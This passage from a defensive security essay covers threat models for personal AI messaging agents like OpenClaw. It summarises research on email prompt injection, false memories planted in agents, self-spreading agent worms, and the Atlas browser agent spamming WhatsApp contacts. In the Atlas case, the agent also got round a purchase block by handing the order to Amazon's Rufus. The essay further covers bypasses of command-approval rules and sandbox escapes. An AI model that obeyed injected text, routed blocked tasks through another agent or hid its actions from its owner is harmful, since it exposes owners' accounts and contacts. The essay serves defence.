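The attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's threat model is "untrusted-but-admitted", meaning that the owner has switched on a route that carries the attacker's text to the agent but has no particular reason to trust them. This category is wider than the allowlist, as it includes group chat members, approved contacts the owner hardly knows, and anyone who sends an email, writes a web page the agent opens or publishes a skill.

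The threat model excludes physical access, administrator rights on the host, help from the model's provider and any way around pairing, and the attacks need none of these. But the exclusion of administrator rights applies only to the attacker's starting position. If the start-up file scenario works, an attacker who could at first only publish a web page ends up running commands with the owner's rights.

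Whether an attack is possible also depends on the configuration, and Maloyan and Namiot define three profiles.

- P0 runs only the gateway, with skills, the command line and file access off.
- P1, their baseline for a default installation, adds memory, skills and a main session with access to the host. The owner confirms the first use of each tool.
- P2 adds scheduled jobs, outbound network access, skills from third parties and a shared workspace that the agent can write to.

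In one of the four scenarios, which needs only P1, the agent saves a note from an email, and the note later causes it to send data out by email. The other three need P2. OpenClaw doesn't ask for approval of host commands by default, so a real installation may be more permissive than P1.

One P2 scenario has been traced through OpenClaw's code as it stood on 27 April 2026. An email recommends a daily health check and includes a web address for the results. The agent saves the tip as a note. Days later, the owner asks it to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. Only the owner may use OpenClaw's scheduling tool, so the gateway would never have given it to an email sender. The attacker reaches the tool through the owner, whose request for the job passes the check.

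A small test supports the scenario. The researchers gave a model OpenClaw's security notice, the note with its warning markers, and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid scheduled job that pointed to the attacker's address. It did the same in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. With so few trials, the true rates could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100% in the first version and from 35% to 93% in the second. The paper doesn't name the model and leaves a full measurement to a later study. Still, the result shows that a written warning may not prevent this attack.

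### False memories planted by email

Two larger studies from 2026 measured how often an email can plant a false memory that later changes what the agent does.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tests an attacker who tries to plant a false memory in an agent by sending a single email, with no feedback. The attacker knows roughly how personal agents work but not which model the victim uses or what is already in memory. An attack counts as a full success only if the agent saves the false memory, its visible reply doesn't reveal this, and the memory then affects its answer to an ordinary request in a new session.

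The researchers trained a small language model to write these emails, using a simplified copy of a personal agent as the target. Another model scored whether the false memory had been saved in a useful place and whether the agent's reply had revealed it. The location matters because an agent like OpenClaw loads some files into every session but retrieves others only when they seem relevant. A false statement in a file that is always loaded can influence every later task.

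The test of the finished emails used 56 cases held out of training. In background runs, a scheduler starts the agent, which writes to the owner only if something needs attention. In foreground runs, the owner asks the agent to check the mail. The two Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, and the other models ran in OpenClaw.

| Model | Full success, background | Full success, foreground | Memory saved, foreground |
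|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 92.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% | 89.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% | 96.4% |

Five handwritten attacks simply told the agent to save something quietly, and none ever succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. An owner who tests her agent only with such blunt commands could easily conclude that its memory is safe.

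In foreground runs, MiniMax-M2.5 saved almost every false memory, but attacks on it had the lowest rate of full success because it tended to print its reasoning in the chat, where the owner could see what it was doing. Better agents don't show their intermediate steps, which makes them more pleasant to use but also hides the attack from the owner.

The emails also worked on two other personal agents, NanoClaw and Hermes. With GPT-5.4, they fully succeeded in 80.4% of background runs on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. Replacing OpenClaw's memory files with a searchable database called Mem0 left the rate at 85.7%.

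Existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 91.6% of the emails. A model trained with Meta-SecAlign still saved the false memory 49.1% of the time. AgentDoG, which reviews the record of a whole run, missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the Claude agent.

Having the owner's request also tell the agent to report what it had checked and done was much simpler and worked better, cutting full success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory 67.9% of the time, so the owner has to read the report and delete the entry. The emails hadn't been written with this instruction in mind, and the instruction doesn't help with background runs whose output nobody reads.

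These rates come from tests that favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 false memories and kept only the 108 that changed OpenClaw's behaviour when inserted directly, which removed many that would have failed. They also placed the emails straight in the inbox, without a spam filter.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) compared five designs for agent memory, each with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They built a simulated office assistant, gave it five days of ordinary emails and meetings to remember, and then attacked it with 16 scenarios delivered by email or calendar invitation. One email claimed that a colleague had a new address, much like the stranger's email about Hartley Foods.

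The agents stored the hostile text about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour in about 60% of tests. Most of these designs save nearly everything they receive, so the high storage rate is to be expected. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker had to get the model to write the memory itself, which is harder. ExpeL, the most resistant design, uses memories as examples of past work rather than as facts, and the attacks changed its behaviour in 28% to 63% of tests, depending on the model. However, it almost always followed ordinary prompt injections, so it isn't safer overall.

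The attacks were harder to detect when they stated false facts or made courteous requests instead of giving orders. A ChatGPT model asked to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of the others. A trained filter called DataFilter caught none of either kind. An email saying that an address has changed looks the same whether it is true or false, so a detector that reads only the email has little basis for telling which it is.

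Torres and colleagues therefore propose checking memories twice. Before the agent saves anything, a model scores it on points such as who sent it, whether it contains instructions and whether it could redirect messages. When the agent retrieves a memory, a second check removes instructions and unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. The strictest version of the first check let through about 15% of attacks on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. With both checks, average attack success fell below 12% for the three and to 20% for Llama. The agent's answers became only slightly less accurate in the memory design they report in most detail.

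None of their attackers knew about the checks. Both checks depend on a model's judgement, and attackers who adapted have beaten defences of that kind whose initial attack success rates were much lower. The checks are probably worth having against mass email, but a security claim shouldn't rest on them.

### From one agent to the next

An agent that can store hostile text can also pass it on. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied text that copies itself between agents without a malicious program. An agent reads the text in a shared channel and saves it to a file that the agent will read during its next scheduled check. At that check, the text causes the agent to post a message in the channel. Another agent reads the message and repeats the cycle.

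The researchers tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the maintainers work on fixes. In each, one message from an account with no special rights started a chain of three agents, with no further human action. A fourth chain crossed from one framework to another. In another test, an agent that could only write files and send messages passed the attacker's instructions to one that could run commands, which carried them out.

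The researchers ran all of this in their own testbeds. They report a 100% success rate with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash but don't give the number of trials, and both models are well behind current ones. They describe several other results only as "high" or "lower". The study is good evidence that the full cycle is possible, but weak evidence of how often it would happen.

Even when the cycle closes, an outbreak grows only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Suppose an agent can message 200 contacts, 5% of them have agents that read such messages, and the text works on 10% of those agents. The average is then 200 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1, which is at the threshold. In a testbed where all the agents share a channel, the first two numbers favour the attacker. Outside such a testbed, nobody seems to know them well, but the share of contacts with such agents will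 rise as more people connect agents to their accounts.

The owner has the most control over the first number. If the freelancer's agent needs approval to write to more than ten people in a day, the average in this example falls to 0.05. Removing a permission altogether also works. In Zha and Wang's tests, an agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but didn't spread the text, and one that couldn't write files spread the text but didn't keep it.

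### The WhatsApp demonstration

On 5 August 2026, the security company Zenity presented an attack in which OpenAI's AI browser, Atlas, messaged its user's WhatsApp contacts, according to *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (The Indian Express, 2026). Atlas had a built-in agent that could act on any website where the user was logged in.

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes an attack that began with a link in a comment planted under a popular post on X. The user asked the browser agent Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and the linked page contained instructions that only the agent would notice. Atlas then opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp Web session and sent every contact the same message inviting them to sign up too. The researchers found no flaw in WhatsApp, and its encryption remained intact, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts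 blast spam to all your WhatsApp*. WhatsApp delivered the messages normally because they came from the user's own session.

Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the AI browsers it tested. The hidden instructions were in Hebrew, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, and Gulf News reports that the safety filters were built to catch threats in English. The researchers also mixed the hidden instructions with the user's real request and told the agent it was in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users.

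In a second attack, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket, but OpenAI's controls stopped it from completing the purchase. Atlas then requested the order through Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which placed it. Nobody had manipulated Rufus; the request came from a logged-in customer's session, and Rufus had no way to detect that the customer hadn't made it. A limit on one agent's tools therefore fails if that agent can pass the task to a second agent that has no such limit.

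Zenity reported its findings in January 2026, and OpenAI says it deployed an update to address them. SecurityWeek argues that there is no easy patch, because the attack uses an AI browser's intended functions of reading web pages and acting in the user's accounts. Both can be true if the update makes such attacks harder but still possible. OpenAI planned to discontinue Atlas on 9 August and says it has extended the protections to its newer ChatGPT app.

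The published accounts describe messages sent to contacts, but not a second agent that obeyed one and repeated the attack. The demonstration therefore covers half of the cycle that Zha and Wang completed in their testbeds, though it used a commercial product and a real messaging service. The cycle might have been completed if a contact had received the invitation and asked their own browser agent to sign up.

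Reports can blur this difference. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) classifies the case as an incident on the grounds that it led to unauthorised spamming of contacts, but also calls it a proof of concept. Counting such entries would overstate how often criminals do this.

Attacks outside the laboratory use some of the same methods. Zenity (2026) says it uncovered an active campaign that hid credential-stealing code in agent skills. This is the company's account of its own discovery, and the campaign involved no spread between agents. The GhostPairing campaign spread from one WhatsApp account to the next by deceiving people. A criminal could combine the two methods without any new technique, so a threat model should allow for spread through agents even though the best evidence for it comes from staged tests.

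### What these results add to the attacker

The remote attacker described so far can send many messages and learn from the replies. Delayed attacks and spread give the attacker three more capabilities.

An attacker can wait without further effort because the stored text can take effect later. An owner therefore can't assume she is safe just because nothing happened on the day a message arrived, and a tester can't stop at the agent's first reply. A useful test starts new sessions, makes ordinary requests and lets scheduled jobs run before counting successful attacks.

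The attacker can also keep a foothold without malware on the host, because a false note survives a restart, a change of model and a block on the sender's address. To recover, the freelancer has to check the agent's notes, skills, scheduled jobs and any files it has changed, or restore all of them from a copy made before the message arrived. Restoring them is possible only if she keeps dated copies and knows roughly when the trouble began.

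Finally, hostile messages can come from a trusted contact's compromised agent. If Maria has an agent that answers her WhatsApp, someone who manipulates it can write to the freelancer from her real account without stealing a password or linking a device. Her list of linked devices looks normal, and her email passes DMARC. The freelancer can still call Maria to confirm a change of address, as long as she answers the phone herself.

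An attacker can reach memory, schedules and other agents by sending text that the model reads, which every messaging agent allows. A threat model can therefore reasonably exclude them only if the agent saves nothing from outside text, can't create scheduled jobs and writes to nobody except its owner.

### What tracking the origin of stored text can and can't prevent

Since the false note works because its origin has been lost, an obvious remedy is to keep the origin attached. In Maloyan and Namiot's design, the gateway labels each incoming text with the channel, person and device it came from. Anything the agent makes from several texts inherits all their labels:

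sources(result) = sources(text 1) ∪ sources(text 2) ∪ … ∪ sources(text *n*)

So the note about Hartley Foods keeps the stranger's label even if the model rewords it. Before the agent takes an action with lasting or outside effects, such as sending a message or creating a scheduled job, ordinary code collects the labels of everything the model has read in that session. The code allows the action only if the owner trusts every source or has approved that exact action on a separate device. The approval works once and covers the full details of the action, so an attacker can't reuse it with a different address.

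The code runs outside the model, which can't change the labels or grant the approval. In the health check scenario, the scheduled job would carry the email sender's label, and the gate would block it. The researchers prove that no action gets through without trusted sources or a valid approval, as long as seven conditions hold, including that every read and write passes through the gate. Their prototype covers five of the ten places where OpenClaw would need such checks, and they have neither deployed it nor tested it against attackers who adapt.

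Zha and Wang arrived at a similar design by studying worms. Their system prevents the model from reading a file that contains untrusted text while the model can still take risky actions. It also stores the agent's draft memories separately from trusted ones, and moves a draft into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format that can't contain instructions. They tested the system on only one framework, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated.

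Origin tracking has limits that better code won't remove. A label records who supplied a text, not whether it is true. If the freelancer marks Maria as trusted, a false address sent from her hijacked account or compromised agent is also labeled trusted. A stranger's words that she pastes into her own message count as hers, as they do with OpenClaw's context filter.

The gate also controls only actions. Zha and Wang's system still lets an agent summarise untrusted text, so a false statement can reach the freelancer as advice, and she may act on it herself. She may also approve a hostile action that looks routine. In the health check scenario, she wanted the job, and the only suspicious detail was a web address she had never seen.

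The biggest drawback is probably the number of approvals. Once the agent has read one stranger's email, every later message, file change or scheduled job in that session needs the freelancer's consent. Most of her work involves strangers' emails, so she might have to approve dozens of actions a day and soon stop reading the requests. Short sessions would help, because a fresh session that loads no untrusted notes starts without those labels. Neither paper measures how much work the approvals would create.

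At the time of Maloyan and Namiot's study, neither OpenClaw nor Hermes enforced anything like this by default, and OpenClaw's maintainers had declined a proposal for similar defences. The freelancer can get some of this protection with ordinary permissions. She can keep customers' addresses in a file that the agent can read but not change, and stop the runs that read customers' mail from saving notes or creating scheduled jobs. The stranger's email about Hartley Foods could still mislead the agent on the day it arrives, but three weeks later the agent would use the address she entered herself.

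## Malware on the host: when to include it

A customer address file that the agent can't change protects the freelancer only if no other program on her home computer changes it. Malware that she downloads could edit the file, copy the token for her mailbox or rewrite the agent's settings. Designers often leave malware out of threat models because an application can't defend itself on an infected computer. That reasoning holds for only some kinds of malware, so the designer first has to decide how much control to assume the attacker has.

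### Four levels of control

Malware on the host ranges from programs that copy some files and delete themselves to programs that control the machine from beneath the operating system. Programs of the second kind work through either the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines on a shared server, or firmware, the built-in code that starts before the operating system.

| Level | What the attacker gains | Defences that still work | Defences that fail |
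|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One-time file theft | A copy of every token, transcript, note and customer file the malware can read | Short-lived tokens, keys in hardware, separate users or machines, revocation | File permissions, if the malware runs as the agent's user |
| 2. Code running as the agent's user | The same files as they change, plus control of the agent's settings and accounts | Separate users or machines, remote logs, revocation from another device | Short-lived tokens, approval prompts on the same computer |
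| 3. Administrator control | Every user's files, and control of local logs and security software | Separate machines, remote logs, revocation from another device | Separate users, sandboxes on that host |
| 4. Hypervisor or firmware control | Control that may survive a reinstalled operating system | Separate physical machines, logs held elsewhere, revocation from another device | Any check that the operating system carries out |

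Short-lived tokens limit what an attacker can do after leaving the host, because the stolen copies soon expire. But malware that stays on the host can copy each new token as it arrives. An attacker who has left can also get new tokens if the long-lived credential that renews them was in the same folder as the stolen ones.

A key held in a security chip never leaves the machine, so malware can't copy it. Malware at level 2 may still be able to use the chip to sign something, but only while the malware is running on that machine. On a virtual machine, the chip may be software that the hypervisor runs. If so, an attacker at level 4 could perhaps copy the key.

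Running the agent under its own user account protects it from malware elsewhere on the same computer. A program that the freelancer downloads in her everyday account can't normally read the agent's folder, although an administrator can read the files in both accounts.

Remote logs are records of the agent's activity stored on another machine. They don't prevent theft, and malware can block or falsify new entries, but it can't erase those already sent. The freelancer would need those entries to work out which customers to warn.

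Revocation cancels a stolen token at the service that issued it. It works at every level as long as she does it from a clean device and doesn't put the replacement token on the infected one.

### The case for leaving malware out

Chrome is the best-known precedent for excluding malware on the host. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* excludes two attackers from the browser's threat model: a person who has logged in to the device as the user, and malware running under the user's account. Either can replace program files, change the configuration and read any data the user owns. The FAQ says "nothing Chrome can do would provide a serious guarantee of defense" against them, and the same is true of every other application.

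The same argument applies to an agent that runs on its owner's computer. OpenClaw now stores tokens as plain text, and its maintainers recommend encrypting them. But an agent that works while its owner sleeps needs the decryption key, so malware running as the same user could take the key or wait for the agent to use it. Malware could also add the attacker to the allowlist or switch off command approvals, so no check inside OpenClaw is reliable from level 2 upwards.

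Excluding malware on the host also makes a security claim easier to test. If the freelancer's claim covered an infected computer, any tester could disprove it by starting with malware on the machine, and she would learn nothing about how the agent handles hostile email.

However, the precedent depends on what the vendor controls. On ChromeOS, Google supplies the operating system as well as the browser, and the Chromium project says that a local user's bypass of company policy may count as a security bug there, though it generally doesn't on other systems. By the same logic, a company that sells a hosted agent has a weaker case for excluding malware on the host than OpenClaw does, because the company chooses and maintains that host.

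### Many credentials in one folder

The argument for excluding malware is based on what it can do on the infected computer. But much of the harm to the freelancer would happen in her mailbox, her client's Slack workspace and her customers' chats, and choices she makes before an infection can limit that harm.

An agent brings together credentials that were previously spread across several apps. OpenClaw publishes a list of where they are stored, and nearly everything on it is in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`. The WhatsApp login has its own file, Telegram, Discord and Slack tokens can be in the main configuration, and logins for model providers are in the agent's directory. Transcripts of past sessions are also on the disk, readable by any program with access to those files. The July edition of OpenClaw's threat model rates the remaining risk of token theft "high" and lists file permissions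 as the only current protection.

Infostealers are a common kind of malware that steals the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes the usual case, in which someone downloads the malware by accident and it sends the attacker copies of their cookies. The attacker then uses the cookies to get into the accounts without a password, and may also sell them.

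In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a security company that tracks infostealer infections, reported one that had taken a victim's OpenClaw files. The malware found them by searching the disk for sensitive file types and certain folder names, and had no module specific to OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's technology chief told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer that criminals have used since 2018.

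The stolen files fell into three groups:

- `openclaw.json` contained the victim's email address, the location of the agent's workspace and the gateway token, which authenticates connections to the gateway.
- `device.json` contained the private key that identifies the victim's device when it pairs with other parts of OpenClaw.
- `soul.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `MEMORY.md` contained the agent's standing instructions and its notes.

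According to Hudson Rock, the thief could use the gateway token to connect from outside if the gateway's port was exposed to the network. With the private key, the thief could sign messages as the victim's device and might get past checks on trusted devices. The notes probably included private messages and calendar entries. These are the company's assessments, and its own AI system partly produced them. Hudson Rock reports no later misuse of the files.

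One infection is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it shows that an attacker doesn't have to know that the victim runs an agent, so ordinary criminals can use this level of malware. Hudson Rock expects malware authors to add modules that decrypt and parse agents' files, as they already do for Chrome and Telegram. If that happens, encrypting the tokens would protect against today's general sweeps for longer than against malware written for OpenClaw.

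### Making stolen credentials useless elsewhere

Chrome's threat model excludes infected machines, but Google has built a defence against cookie theft on them, called Device Bound Session Credentials. Ackerman and colleagues accept that software cannot reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system, so their system makes the copies expire quickly.

1. When the user logs in, the browser creates a pair of keys in the computer's security chip. The private key can't leave the chip.
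2. The website issues a cookie that is valid for only a short time.
3. Before the cookie expires, the browser proves to the website that it still has the private key, and the website issues a new one.
4. A thief who has copied the cookie can't give this proof from another computer, so the stolen session soon ends.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) became available to Chrome users on Windows in April 2026, with macOS to follow. On 28 May Google turned it on by default for its business customers on Windows. Google reports a significant reduction in session theft where DBSC is in use but gives no figure. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) says that it reduces the risk even with malware on the device, but does not claim that it prevents theft. Malware that stays on the computer can still act through the open browser.

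A vendor can therefore make what malware steals less valuable without guaranteeing anything on an infected machine. The freelancer gets this protection only in her browser and only for websites that support it, so it doesn't cover OpenClaw's token files. If OpenClaw had kept its device key in the security chip, the thief in Hudson Rock's case couldn't have copied the private key.

For now she depends mostly on being able to revoke the agent's credentials. After a theft, she would use a clean device to unlink the agent from WhatsApp, replace the Slack and model-provider tokens, end all mailbox sessions and change the gateway token. Changing her passwords may not be enough, because some services leave existing sessions open. A list of every credential the agent holds, kept somewhere other than the home computer, would save her hours.

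A freelancer can't take back her customers' files once they are stolen, so the only way to limit that loss is to give the agent fewer files. OpenClaw advises teams that share an agent to run it on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own user account and browser profile, and never to sign it in to personal accounts or password managers. The same advice suits a freelancer who works alone.

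### From a message to code on the host

A threat model should exclude malware on the host only if the attackers it covers can't put it there. By default, OpenClaw runs host commands without approval (`security="full"` and `ask="off"`), so a hostile email can take the attacker to level 2 without exploiting any bug. OpenClaw's own audit tool flags these settings. If the freelancer has also paired a Mac as a node and kept its default settings, the attacker can run commands there too.

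The documentation includes a stricter configuration that stops the agent from running commands or using file tools and automation. This closes this route, but the agent could no longer find last year's brochure.

An attacker may not need malware to steal credentials. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reconstructs a leak from a user's report on Reddit, with dummy passwords in place of real ones. The user asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent opens configuration files that contain secrets and includes the secrets in its answer. Nobody attacked the agent in that case. If the answer went to a customer on WhatsApp, the customer would get some of the data that an infostealer steals.

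### Malicious add-ons

A skill gives an attacker another way in, because the owner installs it voluntarily. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* examines a skill from ClawHub that claimed to fetch stock prices but did not. Its instructions listed a helper program as a prerequisite, and the agent passed this on to the owner as an ordinary requirement. On Windows, the owner would download an encrypted archive. On a Mac, the owner would copy a command from a web page, and the command would fetch and run a second script.

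The skill contained no executable code for a scanner to find, and OpenClaw's command controls did not apply because the owner ran the program. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* gives no number of victims, but the attack depended only on people trusting what their own agent tells them.

OpenClaw's checks on skills improved during 2026. According to the February draft of its threat model, the marketplace searched a skill's name, description and file paths for suspicious patterns but didn't examine its code. By July it also scanned the code, had a language model review each skill and used the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. The maintainers lowered their rating of the remaining risk only from "critical" to "high", because skills still run with the agent's privileges and no sandbox of their own. Automatic updates can also install a malicious version before the review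 has finished.

The owner should therefore treat installing a skill like installing a program. If the freelancer installs a skill from an author she doesn't know without reading it first, her threat model has to include level 2.

### Web pages that reach the local gateway

By default, the gateway accepts only local connections, so a stranger cannot connect to it directly. However, the owner's browser runs on the same computer and opens pages that strangers have written.

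Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-25253, an OpenClaw flaw from early 2026, by getting a user to click a malicious link. OpenClaw's control page then connected to an address the attacker chose and sent it the gateway token. Anyone who obtains the token can control the whole installation and run code on the host, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026).

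ClawJacked, which the maintainers fixed in February 2026, let a web page take over a connection to the local gateway. Browsers let a page open a WebSocket, a two-way connection, to a program on the visitor's own machine, so the program has to check which site is connecting. The gateway also has to stop a page from repeatedly guessing its password. According to OpenClaw's May documentation, the gateway limits failed logins from web pages even when it exempts other local connections.

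Updating the software fixes both flaws, but the assumption behind them is also worth correcting in the threat model. Limiting connections to local programs doesn't keep out an attacker who can get the owner to open a link, and nearly every attacker can try that.

Some owners remove even the local restriction. *ASTELD* cites counts of more than 30,000 internet-facing OpenClaw installations with material security risks, more than 15,000 of them open to known attacks that run code remotely. An attacker could use those attacks without sending the agent a message. Like the paper's other counts, these are rough, but they suggest that thousands of owners were exposed.

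Agents other than OpenClaw have this problem too. Researchers at Salt Labs found a way to use an email to execute code in Manus, a commercial agent. An attacker's gain depends on where the code runs. On a disposable cloud machine, it may reach one task's files and connected accounts, while on the freelancer's home computer it reaches everything her user account can open.

### What 470 advisories show about OpenClaw's controls

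If the freelancer turns on approvals and the sandbox, her protection depends on whether those controls work. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* first covered 190 security advisories filed by February 2026 and grew to cover 470 by 15 April, about six a day since the end of January.

| Where the flaw was | February (190) | April (470) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 |
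| Messaging services | 35 | 119 |
| Rules for approving commands | 46 | 77 |
| Running the model's tool calls | 40 | 69 |
| Sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Skills and plugins | 7 | 28 |
| Text that the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host system, model provider, other agents | 0 | 6 |

The gateway had the most advisories in April, and 54 of its 121 were rated high or critical. The totals depend on where researchers looked as well as where the software was weak, and reports normally increase rapidly when a project suddenly becomes popular.

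The researchers compared the code before and after several fixes and found that separate flaws could combine into one attack.

1. Injected text makes the model call a tool with the address of a false gateway.
2. OpenClaw connects to that address and sends its gateway token while logging in.
3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the real gateway as an operator, and adds a program to the list of approved commands.
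4. The next command that the agent runs carries out the attacker's choice on the host.

This chain is a reconstruction from code, and the researchers don't report anyone using all of it. The third step also requires a network path to the gateway, which normally doesn't exist if the gateway accepts only local connections. Still, no single flaw looked like a complete takeover, so a designer who assessed each one separately could have left a takeover out of the threat model.

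The approval rules had a different weakness. OpenClaw checked the text of a command, but the computer's shell could interpret that text differently. Between 22 and 24 February the maintainers fixed three ways to exploit this difference. One split a forbidden command across lines. Another used a program that contains many smaller tools, so approving it for one purpose also allowed others. The third used shortened names for options that the rules blocked only when written in full. The maintainers have since improved how OpenClaw interprets commands, but they rate the remaining risk of a bypass "high". They describe approvals as guardrails and recommend sandboxing and a separate host where the owner needs a strong boundary.

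The sandbox also needed repair, because OpenClaw used to pass its settings to Docker without checking them. Anyone who could influence those settings, for instance through a malicious plugin, could give the sandboxed code access to Docker's controls. The code could then start a new container with the host's files inside it. Since Docker usually runs with administrator rights, an attacker could get from a restricted sandbox to level 3 this way. The fix added 691 lines and removed six, which supports the researchers' view that the isolation had depended on Docker's defaults and not on anything OpenClaw enforced.

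None of these routes reached the hypervisor or the firmware.

### Why a closed report can still describe a real risk

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that the model reads, yet OpenClaw's maintainers rate the remaining risk from direct prompt injection "critical". The number is small largely because of bug-report scope, the list of findings that a project will treat as security vulnerabilities.

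OpenClaw usually closes a security report without action if it shows only that injected text manipulated the model, because that alone doesn't bypass a documented boundary. The project also excludes exposure to the public internet, hostile users who share one gateway, attacks that need write access to the agent's own files, and harmful behaviour by a plugin the owner chose to install.

A narrow scope limits security reports to flaws that maintainers can fix, such as a broken password check, and excludes those they can't fully patch, such as a model's susceptibility to persuasion. It also leaves maintainers with fewer reports to review. Akhond and colleagues examined 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's repository and found that only 180 described a concrete security concern. The Chromium project complains that its security staff spend a lot of time understanding long AI-generated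 reports before they can close them.

An owner can mistake a threat model's exclusions for a list of things that can't hurt her. OpenClaw's threat model made this mistake easier when it went from excluding nothing to pointing readers to a list of exclusions. But the July edition applies that list only to vulnerability reports and still describes and rates prompt injection, so that risk has stayed in the threat model.

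The February draft's risk ratings weren't fully consistent. It gave both credential theft by skills and unauthorised commands a medium likelihood and a critical impact, but rated the first "critical" overall and the second "high". The labels alone can mislead, so it helps owners to look at the reasons behind them.

The maintainers do accept reports in which the model crosses a boundary, such as one about a flaw that let it change protected configuration settings. Only the owner's own runs could reach the affected tool, but OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) keeps the severity at "high" because OpenClaw's security model classifies the AI model as untrusted, and the faulty check was the boundary between the model and the operator.

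Under this rule, if the freelancer requires approval for each command, an injected email that runs a command without approval has bypassed a boundary, and OpenClaw should treat the bypass as a vulnerability. If she keeps the default, the same email can run the same command without bypassing a boundary. The damage is the same, but only the first case would appear in the advisories. A product with fewer boundaries can therefore have fewer recorded vulnerabilities and still be more dangerous to use.

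Chrome applies a different test to its AI features. Chromium doesn't count a web page's influence on the model's output as a vulnerability, but may count an indirect prompt injection if it causes unintended actions or leaks information. This test is closer to what an agent's owner cares about, but it is easier to apply to a browser, whose vendor decides what the AI features may do, than to an agent that its owner can connect to anything.

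### Which levels to include

Every threat model for a messaging agent should include Level 1, one-time file theft, because common malware already does it and the owner can reduce the damage. The freelancer could claim that someone who copies the agent's folder once can't use her accounts after she revokes the tokens. To support this claim, she needs the list of credentials, a clean device and a practice run. She should also assume that the thief keeps every file and transcript the agent could read.

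At level 2, whether to include malware depends on how it arrived. If it came through a message, a skill, a web page or the gateway, the threat model must include it, because the attacker started with capabilities already granted. The freelancer should block any run that reads strangers' text from executing commands, or let it execute them only in a sandbox without her credentials. If the malware arrived independently, for example in a game she downloaded, she can exclude what it does within the infected account from her claim. She should still run the agent under another user account or on another machine, so that an infection in one doesn't automatically spread to the other.

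A freelancer can reasonably exclude level 3, administrator control, if the agent has no administrator rights, can't control Docker or the sandbox's settings, and runs up-to-date software. Otherwise, an attacker at level 2 may be able to reach level 3. A business that holds many clients' data has more reason to include level 3, since a dedicated machine and remote logs would limit the loss from an attack and cost little compared with that loss.

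Most owners can exclude level 4, because no attack described here reached it from a message and the agent's software could do nothing about it. Owners whose data would interest a government should hesitate, since they may face attackers able to tamper with firmware. So should anyone who rents a server, because its operator already controls the hypervisor and the security claim therefore depends on trusting that company.

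## Cryptographic assumptions: what encryption and signatures can carry

Every message to the freelancer's agent crosses networks that other people run. Encryption keeps those people from reading the message, and a digital signature lets the recipient check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it. A threat model has to state how much it relies on each.

### An attacker who controls the network

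*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) described the attacker that most analyses of secure messaging still assume. In public-key encryption, each user publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps a private key that decrypts. The attacker can obtain any message on the network and is also a legitimate user, who can start conversations and receive messages from others. O'Reilly's *The Dolev-Yao model* adds that the attacker can delete, replay, fake and redirect messages. But the attacker can't break the encryption, tamper with the directory of public keys or learn anyone else's private key.

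A badly designed protocol can fail even against this attacker. Suppose Maria encrypts a secret *M* with the freelancer's public key and sends it to the freelancer, leaving her own name unencrypted. The freelancer's program confirms receipt by returning *M*, encrypted for whoever the message names as its sender.

1. The attacker intercepts the message and replaces Maria's name with their own.
2. The freelancer's program decrypts *M* and returns it encrypted with the attacker's public key.
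3. The attacker decrypts the reply and has the secret.

Dolev and Yao proved that putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part, next to *M*, makes the exchange secure. They also showed that adding another layer of encryption to the repaired version makes it breakable again.

In this model, the attacker wins by learning *M*. A stranger who emails the freelancer's agent doesn't need to read or change anyone else's message. They start a conversation, as any user may, and their email arrives intact over an encrypted connection. If the email makes the agent send out a customer's files, no protocol has failed in Dolev and Yao's sense. OpenClaw protects messages on their way to the gateway with an allowlist and TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, but neither checks the instructions in a message.

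Secure connections still matter, because without them anyone on the network could rewrite Maria's orders. They rest on four assumptions:

- Algorithms: nobody can break the standard ciphers and signature schemes with a feasible amount of computing.
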